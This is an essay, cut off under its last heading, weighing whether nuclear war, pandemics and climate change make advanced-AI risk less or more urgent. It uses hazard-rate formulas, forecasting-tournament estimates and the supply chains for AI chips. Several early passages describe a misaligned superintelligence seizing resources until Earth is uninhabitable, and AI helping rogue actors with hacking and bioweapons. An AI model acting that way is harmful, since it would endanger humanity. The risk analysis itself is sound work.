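# Whether other catastrophes make AI risk less urgent or more urgent

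## The two arguments and the terms they use

Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are three of the best-known dangers to humanity as a whole. Advanced AI is a newer one. Here the term means AI that can do at least nearly all the work skilled people do. Much of the literature instead uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. These dangers affect one another. A nuclear war could halt AI research for years, an AI system could help a terrorist design a pathogen, and an AI that worked as intended might make wars and pandemics much rarer. So how much to worry about AI, and how soon to want it, depends partly on how dangerous the world is without it.

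Two arguments start from this dependence and reach opposite conclusions. The pre-emption argument is that another catastrophe will probably come before advanced AI, so AI risk is less urgent. The acceleration argument is that advanced AI could end the other catastrophic risks, so it should come sooner. Both are hard to assess when people state them loosely, because "catastrophe" and "risk" each cover several things.

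### What people fear from advanced AI

The central worry is loss of control. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, explained it by comparing humans with chimpanzees when Andy Fitch interviewed him about his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Chimpanzees are clever, but they live at the mercy of humans, whose advantage over them is mental, not physical. An AI that outperformed people at almost every task would have that advantage over humans.

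There is also little reason to expect such a system to behave well by default. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects the reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Being intelligent does not give a system good goals. A goal like counting the digits of pi is far easier to program than human flourishing. And almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, if necessary by building mines and power plants until the Earth is uninhabitable. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

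Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who write about national security, add two concerns that don't depend on AI disobeying people. AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and a sudden lead in AI could upset the balance of power and so raise the odds of a great-power war. Part of the danger from AI, then, is that it could make pandemics and nuclear war more likely.

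In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement does not address how one of the dangers it lists affects the others.

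Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that making AI extinction a global priority would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and that people would see it coming, since it would require, for example, a fully automated economy. They do not claim that another disaster will strike first, which is the premise of the pre-emption argument. Someone could accept that argument and still think AI extremely dangerous.

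Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on building superintelligence, answer the distraction argument in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats, but add that no investor is putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses. This is also somewhat relevant to the pre-emption argument, since heavy investment is a reason to expect AI early.

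### The pre-emption argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The background hazard is high: in any given year, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe that advanced AI did not cause.
2. Advanced AI is far enough away that such a catastrophe will probably come first.
3. The catastrophe would remove the danger from AI, by killing everyone or by ending AI development for good.
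4. Therefore AI risk is less urgent than the dangers that will arrive before it.

This argument depends on the claim that the catastrophe would remove the danger from AI. Without that claim, the other premises imply only that humanity will face one disaster and then another.

People do reason this way. In *A runaway AI tech crisis forecasts a grim future for humans*, a writer for the Australian campaign group Vote Climate One describes giving up a book about the merging or extinction of humans through technology. By 2015 the writer had concluded that global warming would probably bring down civilisation within a few decades, and saw no point in finishing the book. In 2025 the writer came to think that the technological crisis might arrive first. The writer had changed their mind only about timing, and still assumed that social collapse would end technological development, which is the more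 doubtful half of the argument.

Any comparison of dates has the same gap. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares forecasts for AGI with estimates of when parts of the climate system will pass thresholds of abrupt change. Such a chart can show which comes first, but not whether AI laboratories would close when an ocean current weakens.

A more abstract argument for a high background hazard starts from the fact that astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but have found no sign of another civilisation. Some step between a new star and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely hard to pass. The literature calls this step the Great Filter. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports Kenzi Amodei's argument that if the step lies in humanity's future, it is probably not AI, because a rogue superintelligence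 colonising space would be as visible as its makers would have been. On this view, people should worry more about hazards that come before AI. Readers of the guide replied that the hard step may be long past, for instance at the origin of cells, and that an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving the planet. Both replies seem right, so the Great Filter is weak support for any particular hazard.

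### The acceleration argument

The acceleration argument has the same first premise.

1. The background hazard is high.
2. Advanced AI that does what people intend could end most of the other dangers, or shrink them greatly.
3. Each year of delay adds more danger from the background than it removes from AI itself.
4. Therefore advanced AI should come sooner.

This argument depends on whether a year's delay adds more danger than safety. Many people who fear AI accept that a well-behaved superintelligence would greatly reduce other dangers. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that it would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes and would reduce many human-made ones. But he did not conclude in 2014 that AI development should speed up. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he judged the risk of waiting to be low relative to the risk of the AI transition.

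*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the newest full statement of the case for speed. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is not risk-free, because people there keep dying and existential risk seems likely to rise as other powerful technologies appear. An aligned superintelligence could help avert wars and counter new bioweapons. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts the welfare of people who exist but not whether future people come to exist, and this lets him count more in favor of speed. Much of his case rests on the 170,000 people who die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, and these deaths are not part of the background hazard in the sense of wars and pandemics. Accepting his case therefore does not by itself give a reason to think that nuclear war or engineered disease justifies haste.

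So a high background hazard supports neither conclusion by itself. It makes AI look less urgent if one also believes that a catastrophe would end AI. It becomes a reason to build AI if one believes that AI would end catastrophes and that people can make it safe quickly enough. The pre-emption argument also depends on AI being distant, while the acceleration argument depends on it being close enough for faster work to bring it forward in time to help.

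### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The background hazard is the combined hazard rate of all catastrophes other than those caused by advanced AI. If the rate is a constant λ (lambda) per year, the chance of getting through *t* years without an event is e^(−λt), and the chance of at least one event is

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

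At 1 percent a year for ten years, this gives 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. Adding the ten yearly chances would give 10 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts decades with two events twice. Over fifty years the chance is 39 percent, and it passes 50 percent after about 69 years, which is within a normal lifetime.

The formula also shows how large a hazard the pre-emption argument requires. For a catastrophe to be more likely than not before a known date, λ*t* must exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If advanced AI is fifty years away, a hazard of 1.4 percent a year is enough. The hazard must be about 7 percent a year if AI is ten years away, and about 14 percent if it is five years away. Nobody knows the date, so suppose instead that AI has a constant chance μ (mu) per year of arriving. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then λ/(λ + μ), which is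 one in eleven if the hazard is 1 percent and the yearly chance of AI is 10 percent. In both cases, faster AI progress weakens the argument even if the hazard does not fall.

Real hazard rates may change over time. They could rise with new weapons or fall, as in the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now and will drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If the rate varies, its sum over the years replaces λ*t* in the formula. Nobody can observe these rates the way an insurer observes house fires. Ord told Fitch that existential risks offer no repeated trials to count, and that estimates have to rest on the best available evidence and some conjecture.

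### Existential and global catastrophe

The hazard rate here counts existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord's examples of such a loss are a collapse that reduces people to foragers forever and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone would make a poor definition, because humanity will die out eventually anyway, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, and the catastrophe is dying out early.

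A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but from which recovery is possible. Usage varies, so in an early blog post Open Philanthropy, which funds work on these risks, wrote instead of "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, and "level 2" events, which kill everyone. The post rates level 1 events as much more likely than level 2 events for every danger its author knew of, except possibly advanced AI. The limited historical evidence is consistent with this. Civilisation survived both the Black Death, which killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's population, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 3 to 5 percent.

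The difference between global and existential catastrophes matters greatly to the pre-emption argument. Suppose, for illustration, that disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people have a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, and that one in twenty of them leads to extinction or permanent collapse. Over ten years, the chance of some such disaster is 9.5 percent, but the chance of an existential one is about 0.5 percent. Only the smaller figure supports the pre-emption argument, except in the unusual case where the world otherwise recovers but never returns to AI. After a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would still have the research papers, most of the engineers and the old motives for building AI. They would face the danger later, perhaps in worse shape. The pre-emption argument is persuasive mainly when it treats the higher probability of a global catastrophe as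 if it were the probability of an existential one.

Its defenders could answer that survivable disasters sometimes lead to unsurvivable ones. Open Philanthropy thinks recovery is more likely than not, but far from certain, and describes a long stall in science during which a further disaster destroys what remains. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* includes the point that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, through broken international cooperation or the release of bioweapons. Ord finds it hard to imagine climate change destroying humanity, and treats it mainly as a risk factor, something that makes other existential risks worse.

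This answer raises the existential hazard, but it helps the pre-emption argument less than it seems to, because AI is among the later dangers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* argues that disasters that make war more likely may also speed up races between nations to build AGI. If the worst consequence of a nuclear war might be a more reckless AI project, the risk of such a war is not a reason to set AI risk aside.

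AI disasters may be more final than other disasters. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Open Philanthropy quotes, argued that people in stocked bunkers could outlast nuclear war and most plagues, whereas a hostile superintelligence could go looking for them. If he is right, AI accounts for a larger share of existential risk than of catastrophic risk in general.

How much the distinction between extinction and survivable disasters matters to the acceleration argument depends on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares most about future generations should hesitate to risk extinction from AI to escape disasters that humanity would mostly survive. On a person-affecting view, a war that kills a third of living people is roughly a third as bad as one that kills them all, so survivable disasters matter more and the case for accelerating AI is stronger.

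### State risk and transition risk

In 2014, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they relate to time. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, while transition risk arises once, when the world passes from one condition to another. "Transition risk" is Ord's term, from *The Precipice*; Bostrom called it "step risk." The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes that some mentions of it predate his book.

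Nuclear arsenals are a state risk. Every year they exist, there is some chance they will be used, and these chances accumulate as in the formula above. The first superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk. If building it carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, that chance is the same in 2030 as in 2050, unless people prepare in the meantime or make things worse. There is therefore always a reason to end a state risk early, but according to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against delaying a transition.

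Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day but accumulates, while an operation carries a large immediate risk and may add many years of life. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is on the way, but is foolish if the disease is worsening faster than surgery is improving. In the acceleration argument, the disease is the background hazard and the operation is building advanced AI.

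The comparison assumes that a successful operation cures the patient. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* likewise assumes that total risk stops rising once the first superintelligence exists, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned system prevents all later ones. But a single invention can bring both transition risk and state risk. Building the atomic bomb was a transition, and it left behind a dangerous state that has lasted since 1945. Advanced AI could do the same. If many governments and companies own systems that obey them, and some of those systems can design pathogens, the misuse that Hendrycks and colleagues fear remains possible every year. Humanity would still face a hazard rate after the transition, and whether it was lower than before would depend on who controlled the systems and how well the defences worked.

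## How likely another catastrophe is to come before advanced AI

The pre-emption argument depends on some other catastrophe striking before advanced AI arrives, if it arrives at all. Testing this requires estimates of the risk of other catastrophes and of when advanced AI will arrive. Both estimates are rough, but they are enough to test the argument because it holds only if the risk of other catastrophes is very large.

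### The chance of coming first

Let *h* be the background hazard (λ in the previous section) and *T* the number of years until advanced AI arrives. If *T* is fixed, the earlier formula becomes 1 − e^(−hT), which gives these chances that another catastrophe comes first.

| Background hazard | AI in 5 years | AI in 14 years | AI in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year | 0.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 4.9 percent |
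| 1 percent a year | 4.9 percent | 13 percent | 39 percent |

No entry reaches 50 percent. If advanced AI is fourteen years away, another catastrophe would need a probability of about 5 percent a year to be more likely than not to come first.

The earlier ratio for an unknown date follows from the same formula. Let *a* be the constant yearly chance that AI arrives (μ in the previous section). The catastrophe comes first if it happens at some time *t* and AI has not arrived by then. The first of these has probability h·e^(−ht) per unit of time, and the second has probability e^(−at). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future times gives

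P = ∫₀^∞ h·e^(−(h+a)t) dt = h/(h + a).

If AI has an even chance of arriving within fourteen years, *a* is about 5 percent a year. A hazard of 1 percent a year then gives a 17 percent chance that the catastrophe comes first, compared with 13 percent in the table. The figure is higher because a constant rate leaves some chance that AI takes many decades, and the catastrophe could happen at any time before then. When *h* is small, the chance is roughly *h* times the average wait for AI. Someone whose median date is 2040, but who sees a fair chance of no advanced AI this century, should therefore use a larger figure than the table's.

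### When advanced AI may arrive

The five-year column is close to what people with short timelines now expect. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his estimate largely because AI progressed so quickly in mathematics, and AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) goes further, giving a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows down.

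The fourteen-year column matches the view of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems will improve themselves many times over in the next three years without additional computing hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest and a co-author of the 2028 forecast, puts the chance above 50 percent.

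*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a standing panel in April and May, gives later dates. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which most panelists must agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, is 2047.

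The panel's answers put about a fifth of the probability on AI arriving in each of five periods: before 2039, from 2039 to 2050, from 2050 to 2065, from 2065 to 2100, and after 2100 or never. Averaging over these periods, the chance that a catastrophe comes before both AI and the end of the century is about 4 percent if the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and about 29 percent if it is 1 percent. So AI is more likely to come first even if the panel's dates are right and the annual risk is 1 percent.

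The panel probably expects advanced AI too late. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with the eighteen months of progress that followed. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Still, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds no group especially reliable, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the later dates entirely.

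### Where the hazard estimates come from

Most discussions of *h* draw on two sources. One is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives his best guesses of the risk of existential catastrophe over the hundred years to 2120. He put the risk at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 for AI, and 1 in 6 for all causes together. By 2024 Ord thought that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, and that some developments had raised pandemic and AI risk while others had lowered them. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones to about the nearest factor of ten and no risk had changed that much.

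The other source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. It could not wait until 2100 to pay, so for questions beyond 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring," in which participants also predicted one another's forecasts and earned more for closer predictions.

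The tournament defined a catastrophe as a single cause killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. Covid-19, which may have killed more than 25 million, would fall far short. The tournament also counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The superforecasters' medians and most of Ord's figures below come from a write-up by Rose Hadshar and the institute. All entries are percentages.

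| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 0.074 | 0.1 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.01 |
| Climate change | not asked | not asked | 0.1 |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.05 | 0.0043 | 0.01 |
| AI | 2.13 | 0.38 | 10 |
| All causes | 9.05 | 1 | 16.7 |

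Ord and the superforecasters disagree about which danger other than AI is greatest. Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. The disagreement matters a great deal to anyone choosing which of the two to work on, but much less to estimating how likely a catastrophe is before advanced AI, because that depends on the combined risk.

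### Nuclear war

The superforecasters' 4 percent estimate for a nuclear catastrophe works out to about 0.05 percent a year, and the nuclear experts' 8 percent to about 0.11 percent. The two groups differed more on the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100, which the superforecasters put at 0.074 percent and the experts at 0.55 percent. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the superforecasters expected about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and the experts about one in fifteen.

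The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* traces much of this gap to nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Participants also noted that most of the bombs would fall in the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands no one would target. Ord's figure is low because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone, though he has since come to expect larger arsenals.

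History is a poor guide to the chance of nuclear war. Most participants put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some instead counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Others counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and multiplied them by the chance that each would have led to war. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Ten near misses imply about 0.65 percent a year if each had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, but only 0.13 percent if each had a 1 percent chance.

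The largest survey of nuclear specialists is more recent. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. The table compares these estimates with those from the tournament and from three earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected.

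| Survey | Event | Median yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 0.68 percent |
| Security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2 percent |
| Security experts, 2015 | More deaths than the Second World War | 0.2 to 0.45 percent |
| Tournament, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.11 percent (experts), 0.05 percent (superforecasters) |
| Specialist survey, 2024 | 10 million deaths | 0.25 percent (experts), 0.05 percent (superforecasters) |

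The 2015 entry is a range because Williams and colleagues give two versions of that poll's result. The experts' rates mostly fall as the disaster gets bigger, as they should, but the superforecasters' rates do not. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a nuclear war that kills 800 million people about the same yearly chance as superforecasters in 2024 gave one that kills 10 million. Both figures could be right only if almost every nuclear war that killed 10 million people went on to kill hundreds of millions, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

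The present is more dangerous than the average year since the Cold War. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to direct conflict, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, could not be extended past February 2026. The share of American adults who thought nuclear war was at least fairly likely within ten years rose from 34 percent in February 2022 to 67 percent in February 2024. The specialists in the 2024 survey thought the danger was spread fairly evenly across five rivalries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Their median estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 was 25 percent, and they thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. They thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave such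 a conflict only a 5 percent chance.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural pandemics have a longer record. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risk, reports that teams most often put the historical rate of a disease killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of one by 2100 is 20 to 24 percent. The median forecasts were lower because most forecasters believed that vaccines, antibiotics and better general health had reduced the danger. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. Few populations are still that isolated. However, travel, ageing populations and changes in land use increase the risk.

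A disease that kills 1 percent of humanity would have a tenth of the death toll that the tournament used to define a catastrophe, which was 10 percent. The superforecasters put the chance of a disease reaching that 10 percent threshold by 2100 at 1 percent, or about 0.013 percent a year.

Estimates for engineered pathogens vary far more because there are almost no past cases to base them on. The only clear twentieth-century case of a state killing more than a thousand people with biological weapons is Japan's use of them in China. Sceptics in the tournament asked why a government would choose a weapon it cannot aim when it has so many accurate ones. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, that a few people want to kill indiscriminately, and that technology keeps increasing the number of people able to try.

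For extinction by pathogens of either kind, the biological-risk experts' median was 1.01 percent by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.012 percent. Only seven of the fourteen experts finished the second survey, and the institute had recruited partly through groups already worried about existential risk. The two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their figure belongs to AI and should not count towards *h*. (AI that helps people make pathogens is a harder case, because it raises the background hazard itself.)

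### Climate change

Climate change develops more slowly than war or disease. A nuclear war could start at any time, but warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which changes by a small fraction each year, and oceans and ice respond over decades to centuries. Even after an ice sheet passes its tipping point, it takes centuries to melt.

A constant hazard is a poor description of the risk from climate change. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, and that the total risk over a century is Ord's 0.1 percent. The share of that total that falls in the first *T* years is then (T/100)², which is 0.25 percent after five years. By 2040 the share is about 2 percent, compared with 14 percent under a constant hazard. The earlier advanced AI arrives, the less likely it is that a climate catastrophe will come first.

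The total risk may also be smaller than it once seemed. Emissions are well below the worst path that climate scientists modelled. The UN's climate panel has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and most of the existential risk came from the possibility of very high values. But the panel now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than before, and Ord has accepted that "mixed" might describe the change in climate risk better than "down."

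Warming could plausibly cause wars and epidemics long before it threatens civilisation directly, which is the best argument for fearing an early climate catastrophe. Some tournament teams listed climate change among the reasons new diseases might emerge. But forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics already include those that climate change would help cause, so adding a separate figure for them would count them twice.

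### The pre-emption argument on these numbers

If AI and the other causes are independent, the chance of a non-AI catastrophe is P = 1 − (1 − P_all)/(1 − P_AI), where P_all is the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and P_AI is the chance of one from AI. Dividing −ln(1 − P) by the number of years the estimate covers gives a yearly rate. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' medians give about 0.09 percent a year and the experts' about 0.12 percent. For extinction, the rates are about 0.008 percent for the superforecasters and 0.04 percent for the experts. Ord's figures, which include permanent collapse and an allowance for unforeseen dangers, give about 0.08 percent a year.

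If advanced AI arrives on Erdil's date of 2040, the chance that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity comes first is between 1 and 2 percent, and the chance that an existential catastrophe does is between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. On Patel's date, both chances are well under 1 percent. Even if advanced AI is fifty years away, the chance of an existential catastrophe coming first is at most about 4 percent.

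The 1 percent annual rate in the first table is hard to reach without counting much smaller disasters. The experts' estimated rate for a nuclear war with 10 million deaths, plus the historical rate for a disease that kills 1 percent of humanity, comes to about 0.6 percent a year, or an 8 percent chance before 2040. Disasters of that size might only delay AI.

One comparison in the tournament favours the pre-emption argument. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and AI a 0.01 percent chance, a ratio of fifty to one. By 2100 the ratio was less than two to one. But the superforecasters expected AI to progress slowly. They gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9 percent. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for AI extinction by 2100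 from 0.225 to 1 percent when told to assume AGI by 2070. They considered AI the lesser near-term danger partly because they expected AGI to arrive late, and forecasts of its arrival have since moved earlier.

### Whether the forecasts are too weak to use

A sceptic can fairly object that nobody knows how to forecast events like these. The participants in the tournament hardly changed one another's minds in four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this is what one would expect when people look for evidence that confirms their views and won't be proved wrong soon. They also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict unprecedented events.

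Estimates of small probabilities are especially unreliable. The superforecasters' extinction figures for the separate non-AI dangers add up to about 0.09 percent, but removing AI from their all-cause figure leaves about 0.6 percent. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. The effect is probably weaker among people used to probabilities, but the announcement gives no measure of how much weaker.

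The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews short-term forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts, though, were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended current trends. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Accuracy on these questions had no detectable relation to a person's views on long-term risk, so the results give no reason to favour either the optimists' or the pessimists' forecasts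 for 2100.

In its clearest result, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Underestimating AI progress in this way makes *a* too small, and correcting the error lowers the chance that another catastrophe comes first.

The objection also applies to the pre-emption argument, because its first premise is a forecast of a high hazard. If the forecasts are worthless, that premise has no support either. That leaves the historical record, which limits *h* somewhat. No event has killed a tenth of humanity in the 81 years since 1945. The chance of 81 years without one is 92 percent at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 44 percent at 1 percent, so we can't confidently distinguish these two rates from the record. At the 5 percent needed for Erdil's date, the chance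 falls below 2 percent. At the 14 percent needed if AI is five years away, it is about 1 in 80,000.

The coming years could be far more dangerous than the past. Experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 percent. They thought a war between Russia and NATO would triple that chance, an invasion of Taiwan would double it, and an Iranian bomb would raise it by half. If all three happened and their effects multiplied, the chance would be 45 percent, or about 3 percent a year. Most of that risk would fall in the war years, so a person who expects such a war very soon has a real case for a high short-term risk, but of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, about a tenth of one percent of humanity.

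## What war, pandemics and climate change would do to AI development

Most disasters that forecasters fear would leave billions of people alive. Whether such a disaster makes AI risk less urgent depends on whether the survivors would still build advanced AI, and how long the disaster would delay them.

### Disruption, collapse and extinction

A disaster could disrupt AI development for months or years, for instance by cutting off the supply of chips. A worse one could cause a collapse, in which industry and research largely stop for decades or permanently. The worst could kill everyone. Extinction or a permanent collapse would remove the danger from AI, but disruption or a temporary collapse would only delay it.

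Even the chance that another catastrophe kills everyone first makes little difference to AI risk. Suppose that building advanced AI carries a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe, and that humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out before it is built, which is near the top of the range that the forecasts imply for the years to 2040. The risk from AI is then 99 percent of 10 percent, or 9.9 percent. A catastrophe that humanity survived would leave the risk at 10 percent, unless it changed how safe the AI built afterwards was.

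Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give detailed estimates of derailment, in which an outside event delays advanced AI past a stated date. Their figures imply that AI has about a 60 percent chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemic or depression if the deadline is 2043, and about an 84 percent chance if it is 2100. The chance is higher for 2100, even though more disasters can happen by then, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a disaster could delay AI by decades without ending its development, so it could still arrive before 2100.

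Recovery from a collapse could be slow. Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and on optical parts and other components that specialists make at single sites. A nuclear war could destroy several of these sites, along with power grids and shipping. But survivors would not have to repeat the roughly sixty years of discovery between the first integrated circuits and today's AI chips, because designs, textbooks and probably copies of trained AI models would survive in many countries. They could also start with older kinds of chip. Yadav and Reason, in *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, think that training a leading model on older chips would cost at most ten to twenty times as much, which a government could pay if it badly wanted the model.

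### What AI development needs

AI development needs chip factories, electricity, data centres, money and skilled people. Chip factories are the hardest to replace. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and a new factory takes two to three years to build. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that his customers had enough electricity but not enough chips.

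Electricity prices have a limited effect on AI development, because chips are worth far more than the electricity used to make or run them. *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the chipmaker TSMC's electricity bill for 2024 at about $3 billion, under 3 percent of its revenue. In a year, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses about $1,000 of electricity and rents for more than $15,000. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories, and existing data centres could also survive a large increase. Planned data centres are more vulnerable, and Epoch AI thinks a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could end some of these projects.

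Most of the money for AI comes from the profits of a few American technology companies and from the global bond market, so only a worldwide shock would cut it off. Many leading researchers work in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that losing thousands of them would plausibly set AI back by years. Chip factories also depend on their technicians. Yadav and Reason write that the most advanced lithography machines might not run for even a day without someone to manage them.

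The table gives rough judgements of what each kind of disaster would do, short of a collapse.

| Need | War over Taiwan | Severe pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Most advanced production stops for years | Staff and parts run short for months or a few years | Local stoppages for days or weeks |
| Electricity | Fuel runs short in East Asia; grids fail if the war spreads | Little effect unless many operators fall ill | Shortages during heat and drought |
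| Data centres | Existing ones mostly keep running; new ones lack chips | Construction slows for months | Brief failures in extreme heat |
| Money | Falls sharply, though military budgets grow | Falls, then probably recovers | Grows slightly more slowly |
| Skilled people | Taiwan's engineers scatter or refuse to work | Some die and many work less | Little effect |

### What Covid-19 and recent wars did

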